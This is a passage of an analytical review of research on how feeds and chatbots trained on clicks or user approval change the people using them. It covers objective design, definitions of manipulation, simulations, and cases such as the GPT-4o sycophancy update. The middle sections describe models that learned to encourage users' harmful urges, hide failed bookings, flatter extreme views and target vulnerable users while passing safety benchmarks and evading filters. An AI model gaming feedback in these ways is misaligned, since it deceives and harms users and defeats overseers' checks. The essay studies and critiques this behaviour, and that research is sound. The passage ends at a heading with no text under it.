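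Even open influence can undermine a person's freedom to choose. Al and colleagues cite a survey in which women whose physicians advised them to join a breast cancer prevention trial were 13 times as likely to join as women whose physicians advised against it. Some of that gap may reflect good advice about who was suitable. But a patient may also fear that refusing will damage her care, and her physician's advice then makes her less free to refuse.

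The remaining test compares the person with how they would have changed without the system. This improves on comparing them with how they started, which would count against a news service for keeping its readers informed and a music app for tastes that shift with age. But the test would also count against a tutor whose pupil would never have learned algebra unaided, even though teaching algebra is the tutor's job. Carroll and colleagues ask about the opposite case, in which people would have become more polarized without the system. A feed that left that drift unchanged would pass the test. The comparison can show that a system influenced someone, and a training penalty for shifts away from "safe" development relies on it, but it can't show whether the influence was welcome.

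### Eight ways to score a changing person

Anyone who trains a system has to turn these intuitions into an objective, which means deciding whose evaluation of each step counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it favours | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Moving people into states that yield high scores | Converts the conspiracy sceptic against his wishes |
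| Final reward | The person at the end | Producing someone who approves in retrospect | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Serving the original wishes throughout | Obstructs changes of mind, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Serving that imagined person | Can still push people into lives they come to dislike |
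| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment | The highest scores available without altering the person's natural development | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Immediate payoff | Still chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Serving that version | Depends on the designer choosing well |
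| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Policies that no version rates below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

One of the small examples used to test the objectives is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did take up the life of a poet, he would be averse to it.

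Under *real-time reward*, the system leaves Derek alone, because as an unhappy poet he would score −10 at every step. That counts in the objective's favour, but under the same objective the system converts the conspiracy sceptic. It can even choose to influence someone who prefers inaction by the same margin before and after being changed. In another example, a person in their ordinary state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts them in an altered state, in which they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50 in total, while influencing the person on every step but the last scores 185, because the altered person gives higher scores to everything.

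*Initial reward* counts only the original person's scores, so the assistant gains nothing by making that person a more generous scorer. It resembles what Parfit called the present-aim theory, on which people should act on their current aims without giving special weight to their future ones. But an assistant following it would make Derek a poet and keep him writing, however much he came to hate it. It can also keep people as they were at the start. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a client who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought would encourage those patterns, even if he was about to question them. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

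*Final reward* has the advantage that people often understand an experience better once it is over, but it also rewards a system for changing the person who will judge it. Even when there is only one step, the best policy is to convert the conspiracy sceptic, because the convert scores that step at 100, while the unconverted man would have scored inaction at 10. In Derek's case, the best policy encourages him to write until the last step and then stops, so that his old ambition returns and he looks back on the unhappy episode with approval. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a common way of training chatbots, from people's ratings of finished answers, resembles this objective. If so, we should expect that training to produce flattery.

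*Natural-shift reward* uses the judgements the person would have made over time if the system had done nothing. Unlike initial reward, it allows for ordinary changes of mind, and it leaves the sceptic alone. It fails with Derek because, left to himself, he would go on wanting to be a poet. He would therefore keep wanting the assistant to push him, and the reward counts those judgements rather than those of the actual Derek, who has to live with the result.

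ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it comes closest to asking both selves. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

EU_θ is the expected total reward as the person in cognitive state θ would judge it, and π_noop is the inaction policy. Any self the person could become can therefore veto a policy by judging it worse than inaction. Among the policies that pass, the objective accepts only those for which no other passing policy is better for one self and worse for none.

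The rule works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to staying stuck, so the system may encourage either. The rule also protects Derek, because his unhappy later self vetoes the poetry. With the personal trainer, however, the woman's tired self vetoes every nudge. A coach following this rule could help only people who already wanted each push when it came. Carroll and colleagues reply that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its designers might ask whether to build it at all. That question is reasonable for a persuasive news feed but rather harsh for a coach.

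Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend inaction. They slightly overstate this by writing that inaction always qualifies. Inaction always satisfies the inequality, but it ranks below either career in Taylor's case. They propose instead that the system improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit caps the conflict that builds up over time between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another caps the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they end up with.

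The first of these limits allows the trainer some nudging. If the tired woman is committed to getting fit, getting her off the couch may reduce a conflict she already has. But a wholehearted convert to conspiracy theories may feel no inner conflict or dissatisfaction, so neither limit would rule out what the feed did to him. Kanwal and Tran also want change to be epistemically grounded and bounded against manipulation, and the objection to the feed has to rest on those conditions.

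### What makes influence manipulation

"Manipulation" needs a narrower meaning than "changing someone", since that would also cover what the tutor does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al.) breaks the concept into four parts without committing to a single definition.

The first is an *incentive* to influence the person. A system can manipulate someone without one. For example, a language model might copy a manipulative passage from a novel.

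They use *intent* to describe behaviour that can be understood as part of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. They state that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible. One possible sign of intent is that the system adjusts its behaviour to preserve its influence when circumstances change. Including intent keeps accidents out of the definition. A feed exploring at random may show a frightening story to someone at a vulnerable moment, but it hasn't learned to do so.

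*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their account, someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows but doesn't assent is being coerced. Coercion restricts a person's acceptable options to one but leaves their reasoning intact. Deception is only one kind of manipulation, because people can manipulate others without causing false beliefs. They can also mislead with the truth, for instance by mentioning recent plane crashes to discourage someone from flying.

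Covertness is hard to measure because people may know that a feed is personalized without knowing what it was trained to increase, and asking them whether the feed changed them may prompt them to say yes.

*Harm* can mean that the person would have been better off on balance without the action. It is the most disputed of the four, because any list of harmful changes in belief or preference will be politically controversial. It also isn't clear that manipulation must be harmful. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations, mostly because people leave defaults alone. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing deliberation is itself a harm.

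On the strictest reading, the four parts together define manipulation as influence that is hidden, leaves a person worse off, is rewarded by training, and is exerted systematically. An exercise app with a stated purpose may have a strong incentive to influence its users and may do so reliably, but a user who understands and welcomes the prompts is being persuaded rather than manipulated. A chatbot that has learned to praise weak essays to get a thumbs-up could meet all four conditions, particularly if the writer then submits the essay. The crime-report feed's influence is hidden from most readers, and training may well reward it. Experiments could test whether that influence is systematic, but whether the new taste harms the reader is open to argument.

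Other definitions of manipulation use different criteria. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the central feature of manipulation is the covert pursuit of an objective the user hasn't consented to, and whether manipulation is wrong is a separate question. In *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots that adapt to their users, the question is whether the influence primarily serves the objectives of the system or its designer rather than the user's reflective interests. That is also a useful question to ask a feed's operator, though many products serve both sets of interests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. An experiment therefore needs to show more than a change in users to establish manipulation, and a company can't rule it out just by finding no lies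 in its product.

### Asking people how they want to change

One practical response is to ask users how they want to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences change. For example, a person may enjoy short videos but hope to enjoy them less next year, and their clicks don't show that hope.

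Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask its users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take their answers into account. The company could also ask afterwards whether users approved of any change. This combines consent with later approval, and would give the company evidence that click logs can't provide.

The answers would still need interpreting, because people can answer differently at different times without having changed their minds in any deep sense. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests treating a shift as legitimate when the later decisions reflect well-formed preferences, and using methods that tolerate noise when they don't. Platforms would also have to refuse some requests, since a user might ask for help becoming dangerous. A company that earns money from the hours people spend on its site has a reason not to ask the question,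 and a stronger reason to ignore users who say they want to spend less time there.

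## What do learning systems do to users in simulation?

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person. It receives a recommendation or a chatbot's reply and returns a click or a rating. Researchers use simulated users partly because nobody should train a chatbot to encourage real people's addictions, and partly because a simulation shows exactly what the user wanted at every step. But somebody has to write the rules for how the user responds, and those rules may already determine the result.

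### A feed that learns to polarize its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans represent each simulated reader as three numbers, the chances of clicking on an article from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strong left reader starts at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, a moderate left reader at 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1, and a centrist at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Two right-wing readers mirror the left-wing ones. In each episode, the feed makes 30 recommendations to one of these five readers, picked at random, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Its only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the reader clicked.

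Left-wing and right-wing readers change only when the feed shows them an article from the other side, and centrists never change. When a left-wing reader is shown a right-wing article, the program multiplies that reader's chance of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing readers. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on studies by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others, which suggest that heavy exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan.

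They trained the feed with basic Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network version common in industry might have settled on a harmless policy even if a harmful one scored higher. They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each reader.

For roughly the first quarter of the episode, the feed shows left-wing readers centrist and left-wing articles, which lets it identify their politics. In the second quarter it shows them mostly right-wing articles, although they initially click on only one in ten of these. For the second half it switches to left-wing articles, which the readers now click on more often because of what it showed them earlier. It does the reverse with right-wing readers. Articles from the other side polarize readers in this simulation, whereas the familiar worry about "filter bubbles" is that feeds hide such articles.

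The feed shows the centrist mostly centrist articles throughout. This reader is a useful control, because the feed gains nothing by showing them unpopular articles and rarely does so. The policy also carried over to four readers outside the training set, including more extreme partisans and two who disliked the centrist source. All four went through the same three phases. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the feed several times, and it kept learning the same strategy.

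A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It recommends at random for the first ten steps, then always picks the source with the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training favours the harmful strategy even when safer ones do about as well. But the ten random recommendations include, on average, more than three from the opposing source, and each of those polarizes the reader a little, so part of the simple policy's score comes from the same effect. A feed that never showed partisans the opposing source would be a better baseline for measuring what the harmful strategy gains.

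### How much the built-in rule decides

A short calculation shows how far the result depends on the polarization rule. Suppose the feed already knows that it has a strong left reader, and treat the random factor as a fixed number m. Showing only left-wing articles for N steps earns 0.4N clicks on average. Showing one right-wing article first earns

0.1 + 0.4m(N − 1),

which is the larger total when m exceeds 1 + 0.75/(N − 1).

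| Recommendations in the episode | Rise in click rate at which one opposing article pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 30 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.8% |

In the 30-step episode, if each opposing article raised the reader's click rate by 1%, the best policy would show her none. If each raised it by 10%, seven would bring it to its maximum, and the feed would get about 18 clicks instead of 12. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the size and direction of the effect and the length of the episode, which together determine whether polarizing readers increases clicks. If they had assumed that opposing articles soften partisans, the same algorithm would have gained no clicks by showing them. Their simulated readers also can't close the app in annoyance, as a real reader might after seven articles she dislikes.

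However, the feed had to learn the plan from counts of articles and clicks alone, with no built-in information that readers come in types or that opposing articles change them. It still found a strategy that gives up clicks for several steps in a row before any benefit arrives. This weakens the hope that such strategies are too roundabout for trial and error to discover, although having only three possible actions made the search easy. Kasirzadeh and Evans call for tests with more sources, longer episodes, readers whose tastes also shift for outside reasons, and the neural-network algorithms that companies use.

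### Users who form habits

In Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, the simulated users are learners as well. Each chooses repeatedly between doing something healthy, waiting, and using social media. A short visit to social media can drift into a long one, which has unpleasant aftereffects. The value a user puts on an action a in situation s mixes foresight with habit:

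Q(s, a) = β · Q_plan(s, a) + (1 − β) · Q_habit(s, a).

The planning term comes from thinking ahead, and the habit term comes from how rewarding the action has been in the past. A user with a low β acts mostly on habit.

The standard recommender in this simulation earns 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when the user rejects it. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user. Few users settled into moderate use. When most of the content was highly addictive, users mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over their long-term good, and when most of it was not, they gradually left the platform.

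Because this recommender is a bandit, it does lasting harm without being rewarded for the harm itself, as in the clickbait example. It keeps offering what people accept, and they form the habit themselves.

Livella and colleagues then added a second module with the opposite goal, which earns 1 when the user turns content down and loses 1 when use is prolonged. Compulsive use fell, but over time many users quit altogether, which a company would probably not want. When both modules learned from every interaction, moderate use was steadier, and this held when the number of content options rose from 4 to 16. Some addiction persisted under difficult conditions. The researchers chose how addictive the content was and what counted as addiction, so the results show that the design works on simulated users who fit those assumptions. Real users may respond to discouragement quite differently.

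### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A chatbot can learn from thumbs-up ratings the way a feed learns from clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when those ratings are *gameable*, meaning the chatbot can get them by harming or misleading the person who gives them.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model conversed with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations represented those that would get a thumbs-up, and the bottom-rated sixteenth those that would get a thumbs-down. Training made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely, and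 the next round used the updated model. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits this data because it needs only separate good and bad examples, not two answers to the same question.

| Setting | Situation | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for giving in to a harmful urge | Encouraged it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claimed success, ignored the failure or cast doubt on the trip |
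| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Left out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political view | Agreed strongly, however extreme the view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit is thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model praises the plan and tells her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody notices. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under the same training.

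The therapy and politics conversations last one reply and the other two kinds last two replies, which leaves little time for users' preferences to change. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes. The model exploits weaknesses its users already have, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisans end an episode with different tastes from the ones they started with.

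### Finding the two per cent

Many people in therapy would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse, so Williams and colleagues also trained the therapy model on a mixture of users. Gameable users rewarded the model for encouraging their bad habits, and the rest rewarded it for sound advice. The model received background notes on each user, as a chatbot with a memory feature would. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage their bad habits while treating everyone else properly.

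If the model can tell the two groups apart, what it says to the 2% does not lower its approval from the 98%, so the majority's good sense does not protect the minority. Ordinary quality checks would mostly sample conversations in which the model behaves well.

In this experiment the notes made gameable users easy to spot by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so Williams and colleagues also tried less obvious signs. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the link and picked up the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. In another version, the two groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer each user's group from the conversation. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable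 users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with the others, who would never have rewarded it for this. Half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, so the tests don't show that a model could find gameable users from such faint signs if they made up only 2% of users.

### Why the safeguards did so little

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by mixing examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. These examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, but harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly.

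The safety data improved the model's scores on standard tests. Two of these tests measured sycophancy, for instance by checking whether a model changes a factual answer to suit the user's stated opinion, and a third measured toxic language. Training on gameable feedback often barely changed these scores, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The tests include no one like the users the model has learned to exploit, so they rarely trigger the behaviour. A developer who added safety data could therefore see better scores on a model that still encouraged people to relapse.

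Filtering the training data worked somewhat better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before they were used as good examples. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Each helped in some settings, but none was best overall. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often let this through, even though it was shown the error and told that hiding errors was deceptive. This is arguably worse, since a traveller who is falsely told she has a ticket will eventually discover that she doesn't, while one who is talked out of booking may never find out why.

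In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the flagrantly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. It learned from the borderline conversations that got through, and its behavior became more extreme than in any of them. Asking the model to explain itself was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They hesitate to treat this as the model's real reasoning, because written reasoning can differ from the process that produced the answer.

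The theory of influence incentives suggests that a system has more to gain from manipulation over longer horizons. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. But training became unstable at the longer horizons, which they attribute to their optimizer, so the result is not evidence against the theory. *LH-Deception* (2025) sets up ordered series of tasks in which early answers constrain later ones. It describes concerns about deception over long interactions as largely untested until then.

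Much like the polarization study, these experiments have their payoffs built in. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, users who do the harmful thing enjoy it and then rate the chatbot highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic but answer that the training needs only a small minority of users to respond this way. That is a good argument that the danger exists, but it doesn't show how common the danger is.

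### The same training with real people

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran something close to a partial replication with other models and tasks. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate an audience of 20 characters, who chose between competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. El and Zou trained two small language models on the winning texts, then tested each on five measures of bad behaviour, such as misdescribing a product or inventing facts. Bad behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was disinformation in one model's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%. Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, false product claims in one model's pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

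They also showed real people pairs of pitches that one of the models wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain in appeal carried over from simulated buyers to human ones. The comparison did not measure whether the pitches misled them.

Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of its actual users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to optimize for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, varying the weight on hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a low weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a high weight by 28%, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship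 support and companionship.

The high-weight version also began to say goodbye too much. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The high-weight version's helpfulness score dropped by 16%, compared with 4% for the low-weight version. This is a clumsy and fairly harmless form of gaming. The test counted reactions but did not track whether the cheerier chatbot changed its users.

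*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, makes the apparently opposite argument that real feedback reduces this sort of gaming. In its live tests, watch time rose 0.61% with training on users' own reactions and 0.54% with training on a model that scores recommendations in their place. The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of gaming. Training on real reactions keeps a system from learning to exploit errors in a model of users, but the system can still learn to exploit the users' own weaknesses.

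Real people also rate flattering answers more highly in controlled conditions. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each compared four models without knowing which was which, and the two models trained on the old ratings beat the untrained one. An automated grader scored the trained models about half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and slightly more than that for trying to form a relationship with the user. People gave higher ratings to answers with either trait, even after the researchers allowed for length, but they rewarded specific, concrete answers more than twice as strongly as flattery. Adapting to each person's own ratings added little beyond what the model gained from everyone's ratings, so the experiment gives little evidence of the individual targeting that Williams and colleagues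 found.

### How far simulated users resemble people

Kirk and colleagues then repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's profile and stated values, so the two sets of results can be compared directly.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Overall order of the four models | Individually tuned, tuned on everyone, untrained, prompted | The same |
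| Agreement with the person's own top choice | 69%, when the person ranked and rated the same models | 32%, with 25% expected by chance |
| How often the model in the first position came top | 24% | 45% |
| Flattery of the chatbot, out of 10 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Simulated users were good at predicting which model the group would like best but poor at predicting what a given person would like, which matters more for personalization. They also talked about safer topics and resembled one another far more than the real participants did, most of all in conversations about emotional wellbeing.

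The biggest problem for research on influence is that conversations developed differently with simulated users than with real people. When either the chatbot or a real person flattered more, the other tended to flatter a little more in the next turn. With simulated users, the chatbot became *less* flattering after the user flattered it. A closed loop consists of such exchanges, so a simulator that reverses the direction of one of these effects could make an escalating system look self-correcting.

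GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a simple way of using it. Newer simulators are better. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained one on logs of real conversations to produce private reactions and a rating at every turn, as well as the user's words. Using those ratings to train a chatbot over several turns worked as well as using a separate judge model and took less than half the compute. This gives developers a reason to train products on simulated approval, but those products could then learn to exploit any weakness in the simulated user. Even a simulator that talks and complains like real people won't necessarily match how their preferences change over months, which conversation logs may barely record.

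Simulated users are still well suited to some questions. They can show that an ordinary algorithm is able to find a harmful strategy, which arguments about incentives cannot show. They can also expose weak safeguards. There is not much reason to trust a safeguard that fails on simple simulated users, though one that passes may work only for the kinds of people its designers imagined.

Simulations can't supply the quantities their results depend on. For example, a simulation can assume any value for how much one opposing article raises a partisan's later click rate, but finding the true value requires measuring real readers.

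## What is known about deployed systems and real users?

Russell's charge that feeds modify their readers' minds to earn clicks combines four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Companies train systems on people's long-run behaviour, or on approval that users supply.
2. What those systems show people changes them.
3. The change raises the reward.
4. The system learned to cause the change because it raises the reward.

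Companies' own papers establish the first claim. Randomized trials support the second claim well for chatbots but less clearly for feeds. Support for the third depends on which reward a company uses. No study discussed below establishes the fourth.

### What companies train their systems to increase

By 2018 Facebook was using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to push to people's phones. According to *Horizon* (2018), which describes the company's reinforcement learning software, the system is rewarded when a person is active on Facebook and penalized for each notification it sends. It estimates the long-run value of sending each candidate notification and of dropping it, and sends it if the value of sending is higher by a large enough margin. Engineers retrained the model every day on data from people whose notifications it had managed. In a live test, it at first performed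 as well as the older system, which predicted immediate responses, and soon outperformed it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a three-week test in which YouTube compared a short-horizon recommender with a long-horizon one on a small share of its users. Both versions used the same network design and inputs. The existing version scored videos by the immediate engagement they would produce, while the new one scored them by engagement accumulated over several days. It weighted a visit t hours later by γ^(t/c), where c sets how quickly that weight falls. People who got the long-horizon version had sessions with more engagement time. The test did not measure whether their tastes had changed.

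LinkedIn's notification system has a similar design. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that chooses between sending a push notification, showing a badge on the app's icon and sending nothing. Its rewards are predicted clicks and actual visits, summed over a look-ahead period, with a penalty for sending too much. It produced 0.72% more sessions than the reinforcement learning system it was tested against. Both companies' engineers assume that messages tire people, so in this case a longer look-ahead period may well spare users some interruptions.

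Pinterest optimises for longer-term engagement without using reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the site on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days a week over the next two weeks. The engineers examined what people did on the day between the two periods to find behaviour that predicted this change. Saving images and following a chain of related images, which the company calls a "rabbit hole", were among the best predictors.

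Pinterest trained its ranking model to predict users' later behaviour as well as their immediate responses. One new reward counts the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same session, giving less weight to later ones. In a live test, adding downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with some meaningful action by 0.36%, and adding saves raised it by 0.16% in a further test. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports an earlier two-month Pinterest test with about 12 million users in each group. The system rewarded recommendations that people saved and came back to, and clicks on revisited images rose by about 1%.

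These papers are strong evidence that large platforms optimize for behaviour well beyond the next click. They come from companies that chose to publish, so they provide little evidence of how common the practice is.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot companies also train their models on users' approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

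Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, quotes its admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

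User approval influenced the outcome twice, first in training and then in the staff's decision to launch. Even if a company never trained on ratings, its systems could gradually become more flattering if it chose releases based on user approval. Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of selection.

The episode is good evidence that a major company trained on user approval and that users, at first, approved of a sycophantic model. It is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with the ratings removed. The account does not include measurements of whether users' beliefs or habits changed during the few days the update was live.

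### Chatbots, judgement and attachment

The evidence that flattery changes people comes from experiments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed users' actions. The models did so 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

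They then randomly assigned 2,405 people across three experiments to receive sycophantic or non-sycophantic responses. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns of live chat.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
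| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label made a significant difference to these two outcomes, so telling people they are talking to an AI probably won't protect them. The effects were smallest in the most realistic setting, but still substantial for a single conversation.

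The comparison has no equivalent of the inaction policy. In the imagined dilemmas, the non-sycophantic reply told participants they were in the wrong, as the Reddit forum had concluded, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Participants also reported their intentions straight after the exchange, and many people who intend to apologize never do. But the experiments do show that the two kinds of chatbot leave people with different views of the same quarrel.

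Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial on attachment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user. They made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a "steering vector", a pattern in its internal activity. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday.

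At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Averaged over the month, participants with warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness increased faster than that of other participants. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so a two-week trial would have largely missed it. Participants also felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, especially those with warm versions. Four weeks of conversations produced no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

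Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, and the median model released in 2025 was somewhat warmer than the neutral setting. Letting the model remember earlier conversations did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. This is weak evidence against the idea that individual tailoring drives the appeal, though remembering what someone said involves much less tailoring than learning how to influence them.

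The two sets of trials are good evidence that chatbots change people's judgements and attachments. In the long trial, however, researchers chose in advance how warm each version would be, and no version learned from its user.

### A sleep campaign that retrained a feed

The most detailed experiment on a feed tested a campaign to get users of one of China's largest short-video platforms to go to bed. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a week in the spring of 2022, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of these clips had appeared, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day.

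Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost and 100,000 who were not. About 18% of the eligible group received a clip, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign, the eligible group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time on it overall. After the campaign, their total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared, but their night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

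Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been underestimating some people's interest in celebrities. It rarely showed these people celebrity videos, so it collected little evidence that they would watch them. The clips supplied that evidence, and later updates filled the feed with more entertainment. Over the following eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the eligible group's recommendations than of the other group's, and books a 2.4% smaller share. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content gained the most. Time spent on live streams, which the altered ranking does not control, stayed the same.

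Luo and colleagues also estimate that night use rose by 93% among people who saw a clip because of the boost. This increase is relative to average night use across all users, a third of whom never opened the app at night that week. The proportional increase was probably much smaller for people who already used the app at night.

The experiment shows that the effect of a small, temporary push can enter a feedback loop and last after the push ends. It is less clear whether the viewers changed or only their feeds did. People in the eligible group became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category, but they say they cannot fully rule out that the celebrity clips made people keener on the app. They did not survey anyone's preferences. Showing both groups the same feed for a few days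 afterwards would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence on how the effect varies across users is also inconclusive. Luo and colleagues report that celebrity recommendations rose most among people who had previously received a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

### What a short experiment can rule out

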